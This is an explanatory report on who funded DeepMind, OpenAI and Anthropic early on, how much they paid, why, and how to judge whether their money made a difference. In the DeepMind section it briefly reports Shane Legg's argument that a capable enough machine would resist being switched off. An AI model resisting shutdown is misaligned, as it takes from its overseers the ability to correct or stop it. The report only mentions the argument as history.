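# The early funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and how much difference their money made

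## The three labs, their early funders and the sums involved

Between 2010 and 2022 a small group of investors and philanthropists paid for the first years of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can do. This report calls any organisation with that stated aim an AGI lab. Some of the funders wanted a return on their money. Others, whom this report calls safety-motivated funders, paid mainly because they thought advanced AI was dangerous and hoped to make it safer.

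Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three labs, in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence". For years it had nothing to sell. Its best-known early program learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Google bought the company in January 2014 and merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

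Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. It added a commercial arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Musk had left and stopped funding it long before that release. He later sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its non-profit purpose. A court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late.

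Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at the beginning of 2021. They left OpenAI partly because they did not believe it was focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to the news site Semafor.

### Shares, grants, pledges and board seats

An investor in a company buys shares, which are small pieces of the company. A share gives its holder part of the price if somebody buys the whole company, and usually a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Companies can also sell non-voting shares. Start-ups sell shares in rounds named by letter. The Series A is the first large sale to outside investors, and the Series B is the next. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price and puts in a large part of the money, and others join on the same terms. Between rounds the company spends what it has raised,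 and the time until that money runs out is called its runway.

The price of one share times the number of shares gives the company's valuation. Every new share that a company issues makes the existing holders' fraction smaller, which investors call dilution. DeepMind is a good example. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, paid $2.3 million in December 2010 for nearly half the company, according to The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter piece that draws on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. That price made the whole of DeepMind worth about $5 million. Three years later the fund held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or 27%, as Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* found in the British company register. The two figures fit together, since DeepMind had sold new shares in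 the meantime. (The headline holds for each founder singly. Together the three owned 31%.)

A non-profit has no shares to sell, so its donors don't own any of it. A grant is a donation for an agreed purpose, usually from a foundation and often paid in instalments. Most of the influence it ordinarily gives the donor comes from the recipient's hope of another grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, with an in-depth review before any renewal. Unusually, the grant also came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

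OpenAI began with pledges totalling $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, the investors Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston, and three organisations: Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Pledges can impress recruits and reporters immediately, but they can't cover payroll until they are paid, and the recipient may have little recourse if a donor changes his mind. A copy of Wikipedia's article on OpenAI, filed under the title *Triton (programming language)*, gives $130 million as the total received by 2019, with nothing from YC Research. This is a second-hand source, but even if its figure is moderately wrong, OpenAI had received far less than it was pledged.

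Some funders also get a seat on the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A seat gives a funder inside information, a chance to argue before decisions are made and, normally, one vote, so the other directors can outvote him. Luke Nosek sat on DeepMind's board for Founders Fund, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always had a majority there. Even a decision by the board itself may not last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he had his job back within days.

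### The fundings

By his own account, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although he is often named alongside Thiel as one of the people who got the company started. In a forum thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his investment fund joined the Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. He did sit on the board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* describes him as a board member, and the biography for a talk, *jaan tallinn fireside chat 2020*, calls him a former "investor director" of DeepMind.

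The table's figure of $38 million for Musk's payments to OpenAI comes from AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI was a non-profit at the time and Musk received no shares, although AP describes him as "investing" the money.

The amounts for Anthropic are totals for whole rounds. Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A led by Tallinn. The other investors it named were Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with dangers from new technologies. In its Series B announcement, Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor, but did not say how much of the $580 million he contributed or what voting rights he received.

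| Date | Lab and funder | Amount | Form | Rights attached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | DeepMind: Thiel's Founders Fund | $2.3 million | Shares, nearly half the company | Board seat (Nosek); founders kept the majority | The Breakdown; Pulse |
| Between the first round and January 2014 | DeepMind: Tallinn's fund, Series B and C | Not public | Shares, about 1% in the end | Board seat (Tallinn) | *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*; Semafor |
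| December 2015 | OpenAI: Musk, Altman, Thiel and others | $1 billion, of which $130 million had arrived by 2019 | Pledge | No shares | *Triton (programming language)* |
| OpenAI's first years | OpenAI: Musk | $38 million | Donations | No shares; Musk was co-chair with Altman | AP; *Triton (programming language)* |
| March 2017 | OpenAI: Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Grant | Board seat for Holden Karnofsky, with joint oversight of safety and governance work | Open Philanthropy |
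| May 2021 | Anthropic: Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Shares, Series A | Tallinn took no seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | Anthropic; Semafor |
| 2022 | Anthropic: Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn and others | $580 million | Shares, Series B | None in the announcement | Anthropic |

### Why they paid

The funders had roughly four motives: profit, excitement about AGI, fear of AGI, and fear that a rival would control it. Most of them had more than one.

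Thiel behaved most like an ordinary investor looking for underpriced shares. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history on the forum LessWrong reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. But Hassabis had no product in mind in 2010, and a prominent AI researcher had told him that his plan was "just nonsense". It is hard to see how anyone could have expected a profit at that point without also being excited by the idea of AGI, so the two motives are probably inseparable for the earliest money.

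Tallinn invested out of fear. According to Semafor, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and he said of his approach to AI companies, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". Open Philanthropy had a similar motive. It expected most of the benefit of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to come from taking part in the lab's decisions on safety and governance, and less from the research the grant would fund.

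Effective altruism influenced several of the safety-motivated funders. Members of this movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to do it. During the 2010s, many of them concluded that reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI was among the best uses of both. Moskovitz and Tuna gave through Open Philanthropy on these principles, and Bankman-Fried was for a time the movement's most famous donor after them. His motive is harder to determine than Tallinn's because he was also a trader, and could have wanted Anthropic shares for profit as well as for altruistic reasons. The only hint of McClave's and Schmidt's motives in Anthropic's announcement is Dario Amodei's remark that the investors "support us in this mission".

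Musk feared AGI too, but unlike the others, he also worried about who would own it. He held about 3% of DeepMind's shares and tried to buy the company in early 2014, but Google bought it instead. OpenAI followed in 2015, created by investors who, according to The Breakdown, "didn't want Google to get to AGI first". Altman testified in 2026, AP reported, that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk's attempts to gain more control had troubled him. This testimony does not show that Musk's original worry was insincere, since a person can fear a rival's monopoly and still want one of their own.

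### How small the money was

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported that the company raised $81 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion and made this the largest stock-market debut on record. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a higher final sum, with $93.5 billion from the public sale, which had grown by 147 million shares, and $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other chip companies. On 3 December the shares stood at $122.14, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's market value at nearly $2.2 trillion, which is consistent with the rise in the share price since November.

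OpenAI is still privately held, so its valuation depends on what investors agree to pay in each round. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money went in. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and NVIDIA. By May the valuation was $852 billion. The latest figure, $1.25 trillion, comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). It is less firm than Anthropic's because it rests on press reports, and EconoTimes describes it as a target that OpenAI had already lowered.

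DeepMind has had no valuation of its own since Google bought it. The Breakdown gives the price as $650 million and Pulse as about $600 million. The higher figure looks right, because at that price Hassabis's 21% of the shares would have brought him about $136 million, the sum The Breakdown reports.

The early money was very small compared with these sums. The payments in the table whose amounts are public total about $836 million, counting Musk's and Open Philanthropy's money as part of the $130 million that had reached OpenAI by 2019. That is 0.7% of what Anthropic alone raised in November 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is equivalent to its entire Series A about every sixteen hours. OpenAI's February round was about 3,700 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant.

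But today's valuations are a poor measure of how much the money mattered at the time. Thiel's $2.3 million bought nearly half of DeepMind because, in Mallaby's words, "there was no other capital available". Musk and Open Philanthropy together account for roughly half of the $130 million OpenAI had received by 2019, if the figures from different sources are comparable. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it raised its $580 million, which is about $14.5 million per employee. The company wanted most of the money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" rather than salaries.

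So the size of the sums leaves two questions open. The first is whether the lab would have existed without the money, and if so, whether it would have come much later or been much smaller. The second is whether people who feared AGI brought it closer by funding labs that were trying to build it. Tallinn was uneasy about this even as he led Anthropic's first round. He told Semafor he was glad of a lab that took safety seriously, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because one more competitor might make everybody go faster.

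## What it means for a funder to have made the difference

A funder's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the funder not paid. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines it as the value of the world with somebody in it minus the value of the world without them. Nobody can observe the world in which Thiel didn't fund DeepMind, so every estimate of his impact depends on a guess about what would have happened in it.

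A common mistake is to imagine the funder gone but everyone else acting as they did. If Thiel had turned Hassabis down in 2010, Hassabis would probably have kept asking, and somebody might have said yes a year later. Sempere gives an example from charity in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Without the foundation, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. Instead, it spends that money on something half as useful. The foundation's impact is therefore worth $750,000 of nets.

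A funder's money is decisive if, without it, the lab would not have existed, would have started much later or would have been much smaller. It is replaceable if someone else would have given about the same amount at about the same time. Much funding is neither, for instance when another funder would have given half as much, and later.

### Five things a funder can change

A funder's money can greatly affect some things about a lab and have no effect on others, so it helps to ask what exactly it changed.

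A funder makes the biggest difference when the lab would not have existed without its money. Mallaby makes this kind of claim when he says DeepMind had no other capital available. A funder can also change when the lab starts. If the founders would have needed another eighteen months to find a backer, the funder made the lab start eighteen months sooner. Funding can also change the lab's size. Anthropic already had staff and $124 million from its first round when it raised its $580 million, so the later money probably affected how much computing power it could buy more than whether it would exist.

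Funders also affect the terms of an investment, such as the share price, voting rights, board seats and how soon anyone expects a profit. Another investor might have given DeepMind the same $2.3 million but insisted on a majority of the board. Finally, a funder can change a lab's priorities, such as how many of its staff work on safety or whether it will hold back a product it thinks is dangerous. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its OpenAI grant to come from influencing the lab's priorities.

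If another investor would have provided the same money on the same day, the funder had no effect on the lab's existence, start or size, but may still have changed who owned it and what it prioritized. Tallinn's hope of displacing "money that doesn't care" depends on this possibility. A funder can also bring a lab into being and then have no influence over anything it does.

### Replacing the money and replacing the lab

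A funder could be decisive for a lab without making AGI arrive any sooner. Even if the lab would never have existed without the funder's money, the people who worked there would have had jobs elsewhere, perhaps at Google or a university, and other labs might have made the same discoveries. To judge whether a funder was decisive for a lab, we only need to know whether someone else would have paid. We also need to know whether other labs would have done the same work if we want to judge acceleration, which means making a given level of AI capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

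A simple formula combines them:

expected delay to the field without the funder = (1 − r)·A + r·s·d

Here r is the chance that someone else replaces the money. A is the number of months the field loses if the lab never exists, and it is small if other labs would do the same work. If the replacement money comes late, the lab falls d months behind, but the field loses only a share s of that delay because other labs keep working. The formula multiplies the months the field loses in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the two results. The total is the field's expected delay without the funder, which is also the amount by which the funder accelerated the field.

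With invented values of 12 months for A, 6 months for d and 0.25 for s, late money delays the field by a month and a half.

| Chance of replacement (r) | From the lab never existing, (1 − r)·A | From the money coming late, r·s·d | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 months | 0.75 months | 6.75 months |
| 0.8 | 2.40 months | 1.20 months | 3.60 months |
| 0.95 | 0.60 months | 1.43 months | 2.03 months |

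By the formula, losing a funder who was 95% replaceable would have delayed the field by about two months, not the two and a half weeks you would get by taking 5% of a year. About 70% of the delay comes from the wait for replacement money. Even if replacement were certain (r = 1), the delay would be a month and a half. It would be zero only if the replacement money were certain and arrived on time, or if other labs made up all the lost time.

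Using average values for the chance of replacement (r) and the loss of the lab (A) can understate how much an early funder mattered. Investors tend to ignore a field at the same time as few labs are working in it, so a low r probably goes with a high A. If a field is equally likely to be quiet (r = 0.1, A = 22) or crowded (r = 0.9, A = 2), the averages are r = 0.5 and A = 12. These are the values in the top row of the table, where the delay was 6.75 months. Calculating the delay for each case and then averaging gives 10.75 months.

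The formula treats replacement as all or nothing, although a substitute funder might have paid for a lab half the size. It also leaves out the terms of the investment, the lab's priorities, and whether a delay would have been good or bad. Any values for the real labs would be much more speculative than the arithmetic makes them look.

### When either of two funders would have been enough

Lawyers use the but-for test to answer the question behind counterfactual impact. Under this test, a person caused an outcome if it would not have happened without their actions. The test works well for a single funder but can fail badly when a second is involved.

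Suppose a lab needs $10 million, and two investors split the amount, though each would have paid all of it if the other hadn't contributed. Then neither investor has any counterfactual impact on the lab's existence, even though the lab exists because investors paid for it. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If only one of them had lived, the world would still have calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact on its invention.

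The opposite happens when a project needs every funder. If a lab needs $10 million and its only two possible investors have $5 million each, each is responsible for the whole lab, and their credit adds up to two labs. The Substack essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* accepts this sort of result, arguing that if two of three judges vote for a debater, the debater and both of those judges are each counterfactually responsible for the win.

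Neither result is a contradiction, because "What if Tallinn had not invested in Anthropic?" and "What if none of the safety-motivated investors had?" are different questions, and the answers to questions about individual investors need not add up to the answer about the group. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a book that people must sometimes consider, besides the effects of their own acts, the effects of what they do together. He took this back in *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". But Parfit was writing about how a person should act. The question about the group is still a good one for a historian, since each of several like-minded investors might be replaceable by the others even if no one could have replaced the whole group.

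The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way of sharing out credit so that the shares do add up. Imagine the funders arriving one at a time, and write down how much each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, if v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself and there are n people altogether, person i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

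where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. With two funders who would each have sufficed, whoever comes first adds the whole lab and whoever comes second adds nothing. There are two orders, so each gets half. Newton and Leibniz get half of calculus each.

Sempere likes the Shapley value because it is the only rule with four attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, somebody who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's share in two projects combined is the sum of their shares in each. It can also divide blame. In one of his examples, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, and the first release does all the harm. Under the but-for test, none of them is responsible for any harm, while under the Shapley value each is responsible for a tenth of it.

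One objection is that the answer depends on whom one counts. The two investors get half each only if they are the only parties counted. If the lab's founders are added as a single party, without whom the money is useless, they get two-thirds and each investor gets a sixth. Sempere gets the same fractions for a job with two equally good applicants. He also reports the case of a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body and about 45,000 if it counts as ten. There is no obvious right way to divide a start-up into parties, which could include the founders, the engineers and each partner in an investment firm.

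One of Parfit's rescue cases refutes equal shares of credit, but not Shapley values. In the case, as the magazine Philosophy Now describes it, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty other people by himself. His equal share of the hundred is only 25, so if he wanted the largest share he would leave, and the hundred would die. But if the calculation includes the fifty lives he could save by himself, as Sempere includes alternatives of this kind in his charity examples, his Shapley value for joining is 62.5, which is more than fifty, so he would stay.

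A worse problem for funders is that following the Shapley value can lead them to do less good. Suppose an investor can back either a lab worth three units of good that another investor will certainly back anyway, or a lab worth one unit that nobody else will back. If either investor's money would be enough for the first lab, her Shapley value is 1.5 for backing it and 1 for backing the second. If she follows the Shapley value, she picks the first lab, and the world gets three units when it could have had four. The obvious fix is to treat the other investor's decision as already settled. Her share of the first lab is then zero and she chooses correctly, but with only one person left in the calculation, the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual impact.

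Sempere's best argument against counterfactual impact is about coordination. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15, or they can fund separate projects worth 10 each. Each of them seems to have an impact of 15 in the joint project and only 10 alone, so both choose the joint project and the world loses 5. But this makes the mistake of holding Bob's behaviour fixed. If Bob would have funded his own project without Alice, then her impact on joining him is 15 − 10 = 5, and she does better by leaving him alone. (If Bob has irrevocably paid for his half already, she should join him.)

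Counterfactual impact, properly calculated, is the right measure of what a payment changed. The Shapley value is better for sharing out credit or blame. For a group of funders like Anthropic's, it makes sense to apply the but-for test twice, first to each investor and then to all the safety-motivated investors together. Whether a funder is excused because others would have paid is a separate, moral question.

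### How much early money matters to ordinary start-ups

It is hard to tell from successful companies how much their funders mattered, because good investors choose companies that would have done well anyway. The US National Academies called this the "picking winners" challenge in assessing government research grants to small firms. Economists have avoided the problem by comparing companies that barely got funding with companies that barely missed it.

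*The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) compared start-ups on either side of a cut-off in how much they interested angel investors, who are wealthy people investing their own money in young companies. Two groups of angels, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston, gave the economists records for 2001 to 2006. Members of Tech Coast Angels said which start-ups interested them, and the group funded 17% of those that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. There is no reason to think that a start-up with 22 interested members is much better than one with 18, and the start-ups on either side of the 20-member cut-off were alike in staff, industry and the sums they wanted. Including those around a similar cut-off at CommonAngels, the economists had 130 start-ups to compare.

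Those just above the cut-off were 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to have survived to the end of 2010. They were also 15 to 19 points more likely to have a patent, and had 12 to 14 more employees. Slightly more of them had gone public or sold themselves for a good price, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Crossing the cut-off raised a start-up's chance of funding by only about 32 percentage points. If the angels' backing explained the whole gain in survival, it must have raised a start-up's chance of surviving by some 70 points, yet a simple comparison of funded and unfunded start-ups shows a gap of 20 to 25. Kerr and colleagues use the cut-off only to confirm the direction of the effect.

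Their data also give a rough value for r. Funded start-ups were 70 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to get venture financing from anyone, counting the angels' own investment. Every funded start-up had some by definition, so only about 30% of the rejected ones can have found any. Kerr and colleagues concluded that rejected start-ups had a fairly hard time finding money elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2010) had suggested instead that start-ups could simply go to other financiers, because those above the cut-off were no better at raising further rounds later. The 30% is probably too low for attractive companies. The study left out start-ups that withdrew their applications, mostly because a venture capital firm had funded them, and those are the clearest cases of replaceable money.

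Results from abroad differ on later fundraising. *The Globalization of Angel Investments* (Lerner, Schoar and colleagues, 2015) compared near misses at 13 angel groups across 21 countries and found that the angels' backing helped companies raise more money afterwards, as well as grow and survive.

Angels give companies advice and introductions as well as money, and Kerr and colleagues speculate that this help may matter more than the capital. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, studies the effect of investors' involvement separately, using new airline routes that shortened the journey between a venture capital firm and a company it had already funded. The routes made visits easier without affecting which companies the firm had picked. Among 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006, the economists found 1,131 pairs of investor and company with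 such a route, which saved an average of 126 minutes per round trip. After the routes opened, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, with 5.8% more citations per patent, and their chance of going public rose by one percentage point. These effects are small, but the change in travel time was also small. The effects came mainly from lead investors, who are usually the most involved, and persisted after the economists allowed for booms in either city.

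The best evidence on the effect of money alone comes from grants that the US Department of Energy gives to small firms. The department takes no shares and provides no adviser. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office then sets the cutoff. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that a grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The grants had no robust effect on survival, so they did more to change how far and how fast firms progressed than whether they existed.

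The grants helped most where money was hardest to get: among the youngest firms, in immature industries such as solar and wind, and in years when venture capital was scarce. The more likely explanation, which Howell (2017) also favours in *Financing Innovation*, is that firms used the money to show that their technology worked, rather than that investors took a grant as a seal of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict success, so they gave sensible investors little useful information. Oscilla Power, a company developing wave power, won a grant for engineering and prototype tests in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive thought the tests had helped but the government's endorsement had not.

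Winners could apply for a second, larger grant of up to $1 million, which had less effect than the first. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found no significant effect on employment, wages or revenue, although the grant did increase patenting. This comparison was cruder because it didn't adjust for rank, but that should have made the grant look more effective than it was. Just over half of the firms that had raised venture capital after the first grant never applied for the second, presumably because they no longer needed it.

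### Why AGI labs may be different

These studies suggest that early money often matters, that a small sum at the right time can matter more than a large one later, and that an investor's attention has some value of its own. Applying any of their numbers to OpenAI would be rash.

The sums in these studies were much smaller. Tech Coast Angels usually looked for deals of $1 million or less, and Anthropic's second round was nearly 4,000 times the size of Howell's small grant. The studies also measure average effects, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not average companies. Kerr and colleagues counted every company with more than 100 employees as if it had exactly 100, so that a few giants would not dominate the results. This was sensible, but a future Anthropic in their sample would have been recorded as the same size as a moderately successful software firm. The studies apply least well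 to OpenAI, because it was a non-profit.

A bigger gap is that the studies follow companies, not fields. They can help estimate r, the chance of replacement, and d, the length of the wait, but not A or s, because they did not measure whether the world got a technology later when one start-up failed. This could matter a lot for AGI labs, since researchers who can't get funding for a new lab may well keep doing similar work at an existing one. Anthropic's founders had been at OpenAI, and some of them might have stayed there.

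DeepMind in 2010 comes closest to the conditions in which the grants Howell studied did the most good. It was brand new, raised a sum that angels sometimes invest, and worked in a field that most investors ignored.

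## Scarce early money: Thiel and the start of DeepMind

A funder's money is most likely to be decisive when hardly anyone else is willing to pay. DeepMind is the best test of this among the three labs, because its founders sought money when most investors thought AGI was impossible or had never thought about it.

### Why AGI was hard to fund in 2010

When DeepMind started, very few AI researchers were trying to build a machine with general intelligence, and saying so could damage a researcher's reputation. Researchers had twice promised far more than they could deliver and then lost much of their funding, in periods known as AI winters. According to tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book, most computer scientists in 2009 viewed serious talk of AGI with scepticism or even pity. Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that "everyone thought AI was a dead end" and that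 almost nobody was working on it, according to a transcript on the site Versolexis. He exaggerated, since thousands of people were working on speech recognition, translation and web search.

The people who did believe in AGI met in small groups. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, counted 50 people at Legg's talk on "Machine Super Intelligence" at Birkbeck College in London. Legg was then a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL), where he had met Hassabis, who had just finished a PhD in neuroscience. Legg's thesis was about AIXI, his supervisor's mathematical definition of an agent that would act as well as possible in any environment. AIXI shows that general intelligence can have a precise definition, but running it would take infinite computing power, so an investor could learn little from it about what DeepMind would do in its first year. Legg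 also argued that a sufficiently capable machine would resist attempts to switch it off, whatever its goal, so an investor who believed him had to worry about DeepMind succeeding as well as failing.

The timetable was another problem. DeepMind's 2010 mission statement set a goal of reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 2030, according to *Sebastian Mallaby*, Eric Topol's page for an interview about the book. A venture capital fund normally has to pay its investors back within about ten years, so one that invested in 2010 would have had to close about halfway to that date, even if everything had gone to plan. It could still make a profit by selling its shares early, as Founders Fund eventually did, but only if somebody wanted to buy a company with no product.

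Tremendous, an angel investor's blog, lists four reasons for turning DeepMind down in 2010: it had no product, no revenue and no path to revenue, and its founder had no experience. The blogger admits he would have turned it down too. Hassabis did have experience, but looking into it might have made an investor more worried. In 1998 he had founded a games company, Elixir Studios, whose main project was to simulate an entire country with about a million individual citizens. Five years later, Elixir released a game set in one city, with ten political factions instead of the thousands it had planned. The company closed in 2005. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis was so persuasive that his engineers had stopped telling him what they couldn't do.

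Hassabis had also been lead programmer on a bestselling game at 17. His research found that patients with amnesia had trouble imagining new experiences too, and *Science* magazine named this among the ten breakthroughs of 2007. So investors had good evidence that he was brilliant and some evidence that he promised more than he could deliver, and he was now promising something much harder than a video game.

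### The search for an investor

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis later recalled, according to Tremendous. The blogger writes that Hassabis pitched "countless investors" and that almost all of them said no, but he doesn't name them or say how many there were. FindTube, a video search company, quotes Hassabis as saying in the documentary *The Thinking Game* that DeepMind needed people who would invest "because they just think it's really cool", not because they thought it was the best investment.

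Successful founders like to tell stories about the investors who rejected them, so these recollections need some caution. Mallaby's book is the fullest account. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, he talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed critics and rivals, including Suleyman. Suleyman is a useful check because he has since fallen out with Hassabis, his former partner, and has little reason to flatter him. But all the founders, including Suleyman, benefit from a story in which they saw AI's potential early and nearly everyone else missed it.

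The founders spent a long time trying to reach Thiel in particular, rather than asking everyone they could think of. In *Far from being just a game*, a book introduction he wrote in 2018, Hassabis recalls trying to get a meeting with "a well-known Silicon Valley venture capitalist" in 2009, and says it took many requests to get invited to a conference where they might meet him. He doesn't name the investor, but the rest of the story matches Thiel. Hassabis told the New York Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, which fits these dates.

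The founders' year of preparation doesn't settle whether they could have raised the money elsewhere. They would probably have accepted £1 million from another investor during that time, which suggests that nobody offered it. But if they concentrated on Thiel, they may never have found out who else would have invested. Hassabis has called Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, so others may have invested smaller sums before him.

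### The 2010 Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that now calls itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran it, and Thiel was among the main donors. The institute's best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that AGI could be catastrophic. Gizmodo considers Thiel at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. (Thiel has since changed his mind about him. In a lecture in September 2025, he named Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person who might be the Antichrist.)

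Legg knew the institute well, and its conference led him to a venture capital firm, but he disagreed with its approach. Before starting DeepMind, he had written on his blog that the institute was betting everything on a single, tightly constrained approach to AGI, which he thought was almost certain to fail. He suggested it should act more like a venture capital firm, funding several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

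Legg and Hassabis gave talks at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, though they had come mainly to meet Thiel. Legg spoke about measuring machine intelligence, and Hassabis about using neuroscience to help design it.

Accounts of how Hassabis and Legg met Thiel differ slightly. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on the Substack Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which follows the New York Times, describes a conversation at a party at Thiel's house. These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction at the party. Tianpan.co places the whole Summit at Thiel's mansion, probably by confusing the conference with the party.

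Hassabis expected to have about a minute with Thiel, and hundreds of other people wanted to pitch too. He had read that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he talked about chess instead of his company. He told Thiel that the game gets its tension from the balance between the bishop and the knight, which players value about equally despite their different moves. A bishop can cross the board in one move but stays on one colour, while a knight moves only a short way but can eventually reach every square. Thiel was interested enough to invite the founders back the next day, when Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman gave him the full pitch.

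Hassabis's remark about bishops only got the founders a meeting with Thiel, and DeepMind's existence probably didn't depend on it. Thiel was already paying for a conference about AGI, and Yudkowsky knew both him and Legg, so the founders would probably have had other chances to meet him.

It is also unclear how quickly Thiel made up his mind. In 2017 Hassabis said Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". But according to The Breakdown, Founders Fund paid in December, about four months after the Summit. Hassabis also said they "eventually" convinced Thiel to let the company stay in London. Thiel probably liked the idea immediately and then hesitated for some weeks over the details.

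### What Thiel paid and what he got

Sources differ on the size of the investment. Business Insider, citing the Times, reports about $2.25 million, The Breakdown gives $2.3 million, and Tianpan.co gives £1.4 million, or "roughly $1.85 million". Tianpan.co's conversion seems to use a recent exchange rate. A pound was worth about $1.56 at the end of 2010, so £1.4 million was about $2.2 million, close to the other two figures.

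Founders Fund got nearly half of DeepMind for $2.3 million. The size of that stake is better evidence that money was scarce than anyone's memory. Founders usually try to keep much more of their company in a first round, and often sell about a fifth. If several investors had wanted DeepMind, they would probably have bid against each other, and the founders could have sold fewer shares for the same sum. The low price could also reflect the company's risk, since even competing investors might not have offered much for a plan with no product. But it is hard to believe that founders with a choice of investors would have sold so much of their company at that price.

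Founders Fund owned a large share of DeepMind but never controlled its board. Thiel wanted the company to move to California, but it stayed in London. Hassabis said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast, because he thought the power of Silicon Valley was "sort of mythical". Hassabis argued that London had talented people whom American companies were overlooking. He told Fortune (2026) that he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for "about four or five years".

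The founders' success on both points is a little puzzling. If they really had no other source of money, Thiel could have insisted on a move or a majority of the board. Perhaps he didn't care enough, or thought unhappy founders would do worse work. Perhaps the founders would have walked away, which would mean they were more confident of finding money elsewhere than they now remember. Whatever the reason, another investor might have insisted on worse terms, such as a product within two years.

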